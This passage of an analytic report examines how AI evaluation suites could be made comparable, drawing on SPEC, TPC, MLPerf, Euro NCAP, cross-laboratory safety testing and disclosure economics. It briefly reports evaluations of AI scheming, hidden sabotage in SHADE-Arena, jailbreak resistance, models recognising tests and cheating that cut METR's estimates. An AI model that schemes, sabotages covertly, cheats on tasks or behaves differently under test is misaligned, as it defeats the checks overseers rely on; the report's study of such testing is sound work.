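David Kanter, who has co-chaired the group behind the inference tests, explains in a talk how the participants check each other. Each company submits its code and the logs of all its runs by a deadline. All the companies then review all the submissions and raise objections, and an MLCommons committee oversees the review. MLPerf publishes the results with the logs. After seeing a rival's submission, a company may borrow its hyperparameters (the settings that control training) and submit again. Like the TPC's disclosure reports, such borrowing makes it less likely that a system looks slow only because its maker tuned it badly.

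Companies may also publish results that haven't been through this review if they label them unverified. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow MLPerf results to be compared only with other MLPerf results from the same test and a compatible version. Anyone who compares them has to state any differences in division, number of chips and verification.

Companies decide whether to take part in MLPerf and in which division. Of its first results for running models, released in 2019, only 182 were in the closed division and 429 were in the open one, according to HPCwire's *MLPerf Releases First Inference Benchmark Results; Nvidia Touts its Showing* (2019). HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel's Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (2022) reports that 21 organisations submitted about 5,300 performance results in September 2022 and that Nvidia dominated. HPCwire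 also found the results harder to interpret as the companies and systems became more varied.

The gaps in participation were easy to see. HPCwire's *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where's Everybody Else?* (2022) reports that in April 2022 Intel moved from the closed to the open division, which ended direct comparisons with Nvidia for that round. IBM had made claims about how well its Power10 processor ran AI models but hadn't taken part in MLPerf. NEUCHIPS, a smaller company, entered its chip in the test for recommendation systems. MLPerf's rules allow a company to enter only its best test, but then buyers can't tell how its chip does on anything else.

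### Euro NCAP: buying the car and crashing it

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, has published safety ratings for new cars since 1997. European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support it. The law requires any car sold in the European Union to pass safety tests, but these only determine whether it may go on sale. Euro NCAP gives cars up to five stars, which buyers can use to compare them.

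Euro NCAP's members choose cars to test and pay for the tests, and manufacturers can also pay to have their own cars tested. Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer without saying why, which prevents the manufacturer from supplying one strengthened for the test. If a car is too new to be at dealers, Euro NCAP can pick one from the manufacturer's stock. Approved laboratories then crash the cars at set speeds with dummies inside, and sensors in the dummies record the forces that would have injured a person. The laboratories also test features such as automatic emergency braking.

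These car tests are centralised, although several laboratories share the work. The laboratories all follow the same published procedure and none makes cars, so differences between them might still affect the results but shouldn't consistently favour one manufacturer.

When the programme's first results came out, manufacturers claimed that the tests were so severe that no car could ever get four stars, then the top rating. Five months later the Volvo S40 got four stars for protecting adult occupants. The small Rover 100 had received one star in the first round, and Rover stopped making it within the year. Its design dated from 1980, so Rover would probably have dropped it soon anyway.

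The tests have become harder over time, so a five-star car from one year might not get five stars a few years later. Euro NCAP therefore attaches the year to every rating and marks old ratings as expired. The Fiat Punto got five stars for adult protection in 2005, but when Euro NCAP tested essentially the same model again in 2017, it got none. The car was no more dangerous than before, but the newer rating covered more, including driver assistance that the Punto lacked. Because it was rated under both versions, the Punto in effect served as an anchor for comparing them.

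Ratings from the same year aren't always comparable either. The main frontal crash tests show how a car would do against another car of similar weight or against a fixed barrier. When a heavy five-star car hits a light five-star car, the people in the light car are usually worse off, so Euro NCAP advises buyers to compare cars of similar size.

### What these schemes use instead of law

| | Who runs the test | Who checks it | What happens to a rule-breaker | What a non-participant loses |
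|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC | the company | other members, through optional review or by requesting raw files | a warning on the result, or an order to correct it or test again | the right to advertise a SPEC score |
| TPC | the company | an auditor or a board, then rivals | withdrawal of the result, small fines, bad publicity, expulsion | the right to advertise a TPC score |
| MLPerf | the company | all the other participants | objections before publication, which can keep a result out | a place in the published comparison |
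| Euro NCAP | approved laboratories | Euro NCAP | a low rating, since the company doesn't run the test | little control, because Euro NCAP can test the car anyway |

The owners of all three computer benchmarks control the use of a name. Under the TPC's rules, anyone who runs a modified version must describe it as "Derived from" the benchmark, state that the results aren't comparable with official ones, and avoid the official unit of measurement. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have presented its scores on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks as ordinary SWE-bench Verified results. SPEC (2023) applies its fair-use rules to everyone who uses its results in public, not only to its members.

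Controlling a test's name helps enforce its rules only if the name is valuable and someone defends it. If buyers don't look for SPEC scores, a company can avoid SPEC's rules by inventing its own test. The TPC requires members and submitters to follow its publicity rules, but it can only ask journalists and analysts to do so, unless they infringe its trademark. An open-source AI suite could reserve its name for complete runs and still let anyone use the tasks, but somebody would have to pay to enforce the restriction.

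Rivals are inexpensive inspectors who understand the technology and have a motive to check, since they lose sales when a competitor exaggerates. Shanley reports that they began complaining as soon as the first TPC results came out. But they have less reason to report a loophole that they all use. They also need to see the details, which would be difficult for tests of biological or cyber capabilities. An auditor can examine such material in confidence. The TPC's auditors keep what they learn confidential until the company files its report, and even then the company can keep anything unrelated to the result private.

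Euro NCAP's main advantage is that it doesn't need the maker's consent to test a car. The TPC also accepts results for a competitor's product without the competitor's permission, but for its main class of benchmarks, these results go through a 60-day internal review before the tester can publicise them. Members can object that the tester broke the rules or didn't make a good-faith effort to get the best performance out of the product. The good-faith requirement addresses the elicitation problem, because a company that wants a high score for its own product may be happy with a poor setup for a rival's.

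An AI evaluator could use the same rule when testing a model without its developer's help, and give the developer 60 days to show that a better harness would have changed the score. But a developer may be content with a low score on a test of a dangerous capability, so someone else would have to argue that the tester hadn't tried hard enough.

### Licences that forbid publishing results

A seller can use its licence to block independent tests. In 1983 David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. By the usual account, Oracle responded with a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies adopted similar terms, which became known as DeWitt clauses.

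A DeWitt clause stops a customer from telling others the result of a test, but not from running one. Each large customer may then repeat the same work, and small customers who can't afford their own tests have only the sellers' claims. Academic researchers have often avoided the restriction by calling commercial products "System A" or "DBMS-X", so readers learn that one product was twice as fast as another but can't tell which one to buy.

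Companies with such clauses can still take part in official benchmarks. Oracle belonged to the TPC and published results there. It chose which systems to submit and had time to tune them, so the clause affected only results it hadn't chosen. The TPC's rules for testing a rival's product don't remove this obstacle, because they determine only whether the TPC will accept a result. The seller's licence can still forbid the tester to publish it.

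Sellers have a reasonable argument for some control, because databases are hard to configure and an inexperienced or hostile tester can make a good one look slow. But a veto also suppresses careful tests. A seller could instead require testers to publish their settings, or ask for time to reply, as the TPC does. Competition can also weaken these bans. In 2021 the data company Databricks dropped its ban during a public argument with its rival Snowflake over whose system was faster.

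An AI developer could put a similar clause in its terms of use and would have more power to enforce it than a car maker has. Once Euro NCAP has bought a car, the manufacturer can't take it back or change it. Most of the leading AI models run on their developers' servers, so a developer can close a tester's account or alter the model between runs. Models that anyone can download are more like cars, because a tester can keep an unchanged copy. If a shared suite relies on outside testing, developers would therefore need to promise, before anyone knows the results, that testers will have access and may publish what they find.

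### Don't these schemes enforce something?

SPEC, the TPC and MLPerf all have sanctions, so they don't show how companies would report results without enforcement. A company that publishes a false TPC result can lose the result, money and its membership. Ordinary law also supports some of these private penalties, since SPEC's rules are part of a licence agreement and the TPC's name is a trademark.

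But the sanctions apply only to companies that use the benchmark or its name. IBM broke no rule when it advertised its processor without taking part in MLPerf. A company that tests a new server, dislikes its SPEC score and doesn't publish it breaks no rule either. These schemes enforce rules for reporting results, but they don't penalise companies for not running the test.

A voluntary suite lets developers decide whether to run a test, how to run it, and whether to publish the results. The computer schemes restrict only how companies run the test, so the published results are fairly comparable with each other but don't cover every product. The theory of voluntary disclosure addresses what buyers should conclude from a missing result. Euro NCAP can take all three decisions away from the manufacturer, at least for the cars it can afford to test.

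The American state laws on frontier AI do almost the opposite of SPEC and the TPC, since they require large developers to report but let each one choose its own tests.

The objection does limit what designers of an AI suite can learn from these schemes. The schemes show that companies will accept strict reporting rules without a law requiring them to take part, but not that results stay comparable when nobody punishes misreporting. Nobody punished misreporting of DebitCredit results in the computer industry from 1985 to 1988, and sellers dropped the rules that lowered their scores.

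## What happened when AI evaluators ran the same tests?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the same six public models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Two reports came out on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) describes OpenAI's tests, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's.

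The exercise shows what can go wrong when a company uses tests it developed for its own models on a rival's model. It can't show whether two laboratories would get the same score on the same test, because the companies used different tests.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Both companies tested the models through the APIs they sell to software developers, and each relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have blocked the other's tests. The results therefore describe the models, not products such as ChatGPT.

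| Test and who ran it | Main result | Problem for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret (OpenAI) | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score | too easy to separate them |
| Conflicting instructions (OpenAI) | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 | people had found the attacks by working on particular models |
| StrongREJECT, 60 harmful questions in about 20 variations each (OpenAI) | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude | the judge made more errors on Claude's answers |
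| Factual questions without web access (OpenAI) | Claude refused up to 70%; o3 answered far more, with more errors | depends on how bad a wrong answer is |
| Scheming, 13 scenarios run 100 times each (OpenAI) | almost no difference between the companies | OpenAI had developed most scenarios against its own smaller models |
| Long simulated conversations (Anthropic) | o3 often as good as Claude or better; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily | Claude played the user and did the scoring |
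| SHADE-Arena, hidden sabotage (Anthropic) | Claude succeeded more often | the harness discarded the models' reasoning between turns |

On StrongREJECT, OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that the judge's errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one example, a prompt asked how a landlord could hide his prejudice against families and disabled people. The judge marked Sonnet 4's blunt refusal as a success but marked Opus 4's answer, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, as a failure. Using the same judge for every model didn't correct for these errors, because the judge was worse at recognising one company's way of declining.

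Anthropic's harness caused a similar problem. Anthropic had built this text-only program and optimised it for Claude, and it didn't use OpenAI's own mechanism for calling tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then ending their turn without calling it. Bowman and colleagues don't think these errors substantially changed the results on misuse or flattery, but they are more cautious about scenarios that rely heavily on tools. SHADE-Arena used the proper tool mechanism, but they still attribute most of Claude's lead there to differences in how capable the models were in a less-than-ideal harness. They also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because their software didn't work with the interface it needed.

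OpenAI and Anthropic didn't always test the same model in the same way. OpenAI usually let the Claude models reason before answering, while Anthropic switched reasoning off in its main set of conversations. The setting mattered in OpenAI's tutoring test, where users try to talk a mathematics tutor into giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin.

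OpenAI also left results that favored its own models out of the main comparison on that test. Its interface lets customers give instructions in a "developer message" as well as a system message, and Claude has no equivalent. With the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Excluding those results made the comparison fairer but less representative of how customers can use OpenAI's models.

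OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the largest difference, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse than o3. But o4-mini did better than the Claude models in OpenAI's jailbreak tests and worse than them in Anthropic's tests of cooperation with misuse. Both findings may be right, because the tests aren't the same. A shared suite that included only one of these tests would still favour one company.

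OpenAI said that it wasn't aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic were more interested in which behaviours appeared than in precise differences. Anthropic expects such exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much coordination, and it would rather publish its test materials for others to use.

### Three institutes test one model

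Government institutes have come closer to the ISO experiment, in which several laboratories measure one sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held its first joint exercise in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The scores below come from the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, and the last column is calculated from them.

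| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation between institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. Their first results were still 6.5 points apart. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much text the model could write.

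Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the correction. Its first run had marked 10.1% of the answers wrong, so more than 60% of the model's apparent errors came from the test setup. Without the other two results, Singapore would have had little reason to suspect this, since 89.9% is a believable score.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. Britain gave basic instructions, Singapore added four examples, and the United States spent extra time improving detailed instructions that had the model reason step by step. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, even though the task needs no tools, memory or long sessions. A developer that worked hard on its prompts could gain as much over a rival that didn't.

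The earlier example of two developers assumed that laboratory effects have a standard deviation of 4 points. The pilot suggests that this is realistic for laboratories that choose their own prompts or don't check each other's software, and that the figure can fall below 1 point when laboratories use the same prompts and check each other's software. Three institutes and one model are too few for a firm estimate. The model also scored close to the maximum on GSM8K, which left little room for the corrected scores to differ. The institutes met every week and had no model to sell, so rival companies' results might well differ more.

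### From comparing laboratories to sharing one

The network's next exercise tested models in several languages. Reviewers disagreed about the same answers even when they worked in the same language and had detailed guides, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institute also concluded that joint tests work better on common software.

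In the third exercise, on AI agents, the network centralised testing further. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the main tests of fraud and data leaks for all members. Other members translated the 156 tasks and judged the transcripts in their own languages. This removed differences in how institutes ran the tests but not in how they judged the results. Some reviewers always chose pass or fail, while others more readily answered "not applicable".

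The effect appears in the English results for one model, called Model A in the exercise. The Canadian team reports a pass rate of 57.1%, and the French team reports 60%. This gap of four or five tasks may exist because the teams treated the unclassifiable cases differently. Two model judges did much worse. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

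For the cybersecurity tests, three members ran the evaluations themselves. They were the British institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office, whose part the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes. They tested two open models on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. Everyone started from the same baseline:

| Condition | Baseline |
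|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 |
| Attempts per task | 10 |
| Token limit | 2.5 million |
| Tools | command line and Python |

Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success. A higher temperature lowered Model E's performance but not Model F's, although the report's closing list of findings swaps the two models. Doubling the token limit added almost no successes, whereas the British institute later found large gains from higher limits on its simulated networks. The older models often used the extra tokens to repeat themselves, so a limit that is ample for one generation of models may be too low for the next.

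This strand provides only limited, indirect evidence about differences between institutes. Seah and colleagues analysed the results with a statistical model that has terms for the settings but none for the institute. If one institute's scores were always a little lower, that difference could appear as an effect of whichever setting that institute had changed. Most settings had no clear effect, so large differences between the institutes seem unlikely.

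Shared tasks can also give every laboratory the same wrong result. One InterCode prompt directed the model to "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually called "encrypt.py", which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A search found signs of test environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. More capable models might have worked around the faults, but three institutes using the same broken task could have agreed closely on scores that were too low.

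In June 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes returned to comparing separate setups. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 everyday jobs, such as onboarding an employee or handling a refund, in which an agent might expose private data without anyone attacking it. The institutes agreed on the scenarios, the main features of the harness and the scoring criteria. Each then built its own version, partly to see whether the implementation would change the findings.

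Both versions used a language model to play the human user. In the Korean version, the agent had to call the user as a tool to ask a question, while the Singaporean harness alternated between the agent and the user. An agent that rarely asks questions might therefore get less information in the Korean version and do worse as a result.

Under the scoring rules, a harness that caused more agents to get stuck could make them look safer. Each task had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email contained a secret access key. A safety criterion didn't count if the agent never reached the relevant step. An agent that followed 2 of 10 safety rules and got stuck before it could break the other 8 would score 100% on safety. The institutes therefore also recorded how often criteria didn't count.

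None of the three agents handled every scenario both correctly and safely. That conclusion is probably robust, but two laboratories could both reach it even if their scores differed by 30 points.

### Developers' figures and outside runs

The best-known gap between a developer's result and an outside evaluator's is on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%.

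Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, let the model use more computing power, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of Epoch's 290. The different problem set probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 were solved. Even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, the score on those would have been only about 16%.

The model was also different. OpenAI had tested an early version of o3 in December, and it tuned the released version more for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's figure may have been accurate for the system it tested, but customers couldn't buy that system. Since the model, harness, budget and problems may all have differed, outsiders can't tell how much of the 15-point difference each one caused.

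Two results from 2026 were much closer. Anthropic reported a score of 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, got 60%. Chance alone could explain this gap. If a test had 100 tasks and the outcome on a third of them were as random as a coin toss, two single runs by the same laboratory would typically differ by about 4 points.

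The Terminal-Bench result is mildly reassuring, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had no reason to favour OpenAI's model. But the effects of different settings on the two scores could also have cancelled out by chance. Neither case is typical enough to generalise from, and differences of more than 5% were common in Reuel and colleagues' database.

### When one body runs every test

METR's time horizons are the clearest example of one evaluator running the same capability tests on different models. OpenAI points out that METR uses shared tasks and harnesses, and the same scoring and curve-fitting method for all the models in a batch. In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks and replaced its testing software, Vivaria, with the British institute's Inspect. It announced the change as Time Horizon 1.1 and retested models instead of adding new results to the old ones.

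Retesting made a considerable difference:

| Model | Earlier estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Ratio between them | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Dividing Opus 4.5's new estimate by GPT-5's old one gives a ratio of 2.3, which is higher than the ratio on either version of the test. All these estimates have wide error ranges, but the table shows why a suite's owner has to retest old models after a change and can't add the same correction to every score. Retesting is possible only while the old models remain available, and developers regularly withdraw them.

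MLCommons does something similar for safety with AILuminate. It uses the same judges for every model and runs the private prompts itself, so a developer can't run the official test repeatedly and publish the best score. The first results, in December 2024, covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others. MLCommons still has to trust developers with the prompts to some extent, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt during testing.

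AILuminate's "Good" grade, the middle of five, is relative to a reference model. MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* gives Llama 3.1 405B this grade overall. For a single type of harm, the grade allows up to 1.5 times the reference model's rate of unsafe answers. The published boundaries put this limit at 45.2% for weapons of mass destruction and 14.7% for hate speech. "Good" therefore means about as safe as the reference model, which must itself have given unsafe answers to about 30% of the weapons prompts. A buyer can use the grade to compare models, but a regulator couldn't use it as a danger threshold.

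Having one central body run the tests removes the differences between laboratories and stops developers from choosing the tasks, runs and judges. But it also removes the easiest way to discover a mistake, which is to compare results from different laboratories. If Singapore had been the only institute to run GSM8K, the only official score would have been 89.9%, and nobody would have had a reason to look for a bug. A bug that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, but a limit on answer length hurts models that write long answers, so the ranking could be wrong too. The central body could guard against such mistakes by having a second laboratory run part of the suite on one model.

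Having one evaluator run the tests doesn't give it equal access to every model either. According to NPR, outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and no law requires a company to give them more. One developer may provide its model's private reasoning and a version without safeguards, while another provides neither. The evaluator can run the same tasks on both models but can't search equally well for cheating. In one case, accounting for cheating cut METR's estimate by about half. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and subsidised computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. It says it takes no other payment from them and chooses its own methods.

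Harness fit also remains a problem. Anthropic was in effect a central laboratory when it ran all six models in one harness, and the harness still suited Claude better. A neutral body has no motive to favour one company, but its software may still suit one company's models better, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed. Running the tests in several harnesses would reveal the problem but would cost more.

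Finally, an evaluator who tests before release may not be testing the final model. The American and British institutes had only limited time with o1 before its release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Testing after release avoids this problem, much as Euro NCAP avoids it by buying cars from dealers, but the results come too late to influence the release decision. The evaluator could do both and keep the second test short, since on 100 tasks a drop like o3's, from 25% to 10%, would be nearly three times the standard error.

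## Why would a developer adopt a shared suite, or drop it?

Companies sometimes publish test results that no law requires. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that if a seller can prove its quality, buyers will take its silence as a bad sign, which pushes almost every seller to publish.

### Three developers with scores of 80, 60 and 40

Suppose three developers run the same suite and score 80, 60 and 40. Buyers know the three scores but not which developer got which, and they will pay in proportion to the score they expect. Publishing costs nothing, and nobody can publish a false score.

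If all three stay silent, buyers value each model at 60, the average. The developer with 80 gains 20 points by publishing, so it does. Buyers then know the other two have 60 and 40, and value each at 50. The developer with 60 now gains 10 points by publishing, so it publishes too, and buyers know the last developer has 40.

| Who has published | Buyers' value for a silent developer | Next developer to decide | Gain from publishing | Gain if publishing costs 12 |
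|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 60 | the one with 80 | 20 | 8 |
| 80 | 50 | the one with 60 | 10 | −2 |
| 80 and 60 | 40 | the one with 40 | 0 | −12 |

In practice, publishing takes staff time and computing power, and may reveal secrets. If these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 12 points, the developer with 80 still publishes, but the developer with 60 stays silent because publishing would gain it only 10 points. Buyers then value both silent developers at 50, which is too low for the one with 60 and too high for the other.

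This outcome depends on what buyers expect. If they expected the developer with 60 to publish, they would take its silence to mean a score of 40. Publishing would then gain it 20 points at a cost of 12, so it would publish. Either outcome can last once buyers expect it. A shared suite may therefore be harder to launch than to keep going.

### When silence doesn't look bad

Silence is less damaging if buyers can't tell whether a developer ran the suite. Suppose three more developers, whose models are worth 60 on average, have never run it. The developers with models worth 80 and 60 still publish if publishing costs nothing. But the one with a model worth 40 can now stay silent, and buyers will value its model at 55, the average of the four silent models, which is 15 points more than it is worth. The suite's owner could prevent this by publishing a list of every developer that has run the suite.

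Some buyers also infer nothing from a developer's silence. If half of all buyers value every silent developer at 60, whatever the other developers do, then the developer with 40 gets an average value of 50 when it alone stays silent, because the other half value it at 40.

A developer that does badly on the shared suite can also advertise a better result from another test. Most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted appeared in only one developer's announcements, so buyers can't treat every missing score as a sign of poor performance.

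The theory also assumes that buyers can check the scores. If the developer with 40 could claim 80 without risk, buyers would learn to ignore such claims and value everyone at 60 again. AI developers probably don't invent scores often, but they choose the harness and the number of attempts. If those choices can add 20 points, a published 60 may come from a model that would score 40 under a rival's conditions.

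### Health plans that stopped publishing their scores

American health plans provide a good test of the theory. Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) are insurers that provide care through a limited network of doctors and hospitals. In the 1990s they could decide each year whether to publish their scores through the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a nonprofit. According to PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, the plans reported on the same fixed set of measures, such as the share of women who had had a mammogram.

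McCormick and colleagues (2002), in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, divided the health plans into thirds by score and checked which still published their scores a year later. Of the 329 plans that published in 1997, 161 (49%) withdrew in 1998. Public Citizen, a consumer group whose researchers worked on the study, counts 228 withdrawals over 1998 and 1999, which leaves 67 for the second year. Low scorers were at least three times as likely to withdraw as high scorers, according to KFF Health News' *HMOs with Low Ratings More Likely Than Higher-Rated HMOs To Keep Scores*.

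Withdrawals like these raise the industry's average published score even if no plan improves. Suppose a third of the plans score 80, a third 60 and a third 40. If 20% of the top group, 40% of the middle group and 60% of the bottom group withdraw, the average published score rises from 60 to about 64.

The theory correctly predicts that low scorers are more likely to withhold their results, but it doesn't explain why so many plans could do so without much consequence. If buyers had treated silence as a bad sign, a low scorer would have gained little by withdrawing, especially as its previous score was already public. Many buyers may have given the scores little attention. When Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, published ratings of HMOs, the customer satisfaction ratings affected which plans people joined, but the other measures did not. AI buyers may likewise notice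 a familiar coding score and ignore a missing result on a virology test.

Some plans may have withdrawn for other reasons. For example, a plan with poor records could both score badly and find reporting expensive. McCormick and colleagues adjusted for the type of plan and how it collected its data, but this deals with only part of the problem. Some of these researchers also had strong views on the industry, and Managed Care, a trade magazine, calls one of them a longtime critic. But a separate study by Joseph Thompson and colleagues also found that performance was closely associated with whether a plan released its scores, according to The Commonwealth Fund (2003), which funded the study.

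Ginger Zhe Jin (2005), in *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, found that HMOs used disclosure to set themselves apart from competitors, but disclosed less often in highly competitive markets. One explanation is that two plans with nearly identical published scores have little left to compete on except price. Leading AI developers may also worry about having to compete on price. A common suite that puts three models within a point of each other helps buyers bargain, whereas each developer can look like the leader on a test it picked itself.

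A small penalty for not reporting may not be enough to make developers share their results. American hospices lose money if they don't report quality data to the government, yet *In Search of Hospice Information* found that for-profit hospices were less likely than nonprofit ones to have results on the government's comparison website. The study raises the concern that some for-profit hospices withhold bad results, but it doesn't prove this. The published results were also of limited use to patients because the average was above 93% on all but one measure.

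### What a developer could gain

A good score on a respected suite improves a developer's reputation, which mainly motivates developers that expect to do well. Large customers could give the others a reason to publish by refusing to buy untested models. In the example with a publishing cost of 12, the developer with 60 nets 48 points by publishing and 50 by staying silent. It would do better by publishing if just over 4% of buyers refused to deal with silent developers. The developer with 40 would follow if more than 30% refused. A government department or a group of banks could therefore have more influence through a purchasing rule than through publicity, as long as the rule named one suite and required all of it.

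An insurer could give developers a reason to adopt the suite by charging less to cover those that had run it. It would have more reason than most buyers to check the result, because it pays if the result is wrong. But it would need to know how scores relate to losses, and there is probably too little claims history yet to work that out.

Legal liability could push a developer to adopt a suite or to drop it. If most companies ran a suite, a court might treat failure to run it as a sign of carelessness. But a bad result creates evidence that the developer knew about a danger. The Dumfries House Principles, which AI executives launched with King Charles III on 4 December 2026, call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles are voluntary, but courts often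 ask what a company could have foreseen, and a harm is easier to foresee after a test has found it. A developer's lawyers might therefore prefer a narrow test to a thorough one. They might also advise against naming the suite in the developer's safety framework, because some state laws would then oblige the developer to run it.

A developer may also want a predictable release. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security, and later restricted an OpenAI model similarly. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the government was negotiating voluntary standards with developers in July. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for new models and clarify who could have access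 to them. If passing an agreed suite made a suspension much less likely, developers would have a strong reason to run it. This incentive would resemble the regulators' endorsement of the arthritis outcomes, and running the suite would then be barely voluntary.

Developers may also hope that a voluntary suite will prevent a stricter law. This is a weaker reason for any single company, because developers that paid nothing towards the suite would benefit too. It also doesn't fit every company's stated position. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Such a company may want a suite to influence the future law, since legislators tend to borrow existing tests.

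### What it could lose

The direct cost of running a shared suite is minor for the largest developers. A pair of runs like GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 costs tens of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a small company or a university.

Outside evaluators often need weeks to run a shared suite, and a developer that expects a rival to launch next week may not want to wait. A waiting period is easier to accept when rivals have accepted it too, because no developer loses its place if all of them wait equally long.

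Outside testers may also learn a developer's secrets. A good test of dangerous capabilities may require access to the model's private reasoning and to a version without safeguards, both of which would be useful to a rival. The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that developers can manage this risk, at least for models they have already released.

A bad result is the hardest drawback to plan for, because the developer doesn't know in advance whether it will get one. A developer that does can lose customers and may have to delay the release or add safeguards. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Without a threshold, a bad score on a shared suite would have no automatic consequence, which makes the suite less risky to adopt but also less useful.

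These incentives change with each new model. A developer may adopt a suite when its model leads and drop it two years later when a rival's does. It could plausibly say that the suite is outdated, since AI tests do become outdated quickly. One way to discourage this is to have developers commit to using the suite for a fixed number of releases before they see any results, and to mark each missing result in the published table.

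### Who wants a high danger score?

Everyone in the example agrees that 80 is better than 40, but they may not agree on a test of hacking skill. A company that wants help finding flaws in its own software would prefer the model that scores 80, while a regulator would worry about it. If a developer publishes nothing, the customer may suspect a low score and the regulator a high one. The developer doesn't know which suspicion will harm it more, and outsiders can't work out the score from its silence.

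Developers already present cybersecurity scores as measures of either ability or risk. Z.ai, for instance, presented its CyberGym score as a measure of ability. A high score on questions about growing dangerous viruses would probably attract fewer customers, so biological results have less value as advertising.

| What the suite measures | Score the developer wants | Likely distortion | Most useful control |
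|---|---|---|---|
| general capability, such as coding | high | too much tuning, or publishing only the best run | fixed attempts and a common harness |
| dangerous capability, such as help with weapons | usually low, but sometimes high for cyber | weak elicitation | outside testers with time and full access |
| behaviour, such as refusals or deception | few failures | a lenient judge, or a model that recognises the test | a common judge and access to the model's reasoning |

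A single set of rules would therefore work badly for all three. On a coding test, a developer will spend weeks finding the best prompts without being asked, so the suite's owner has to limit the tuning. On a weapons test, the developer wants a low score and can get one by making no special effort. Strict limits on attempts and tools would help it get that score, while making its report look more rigorous.

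Combining the results into one total would make the problem worse. A developer could offset a bad safety result with a good coding result, and a higher danger score might raise or lower the total depending on who designed the formula.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

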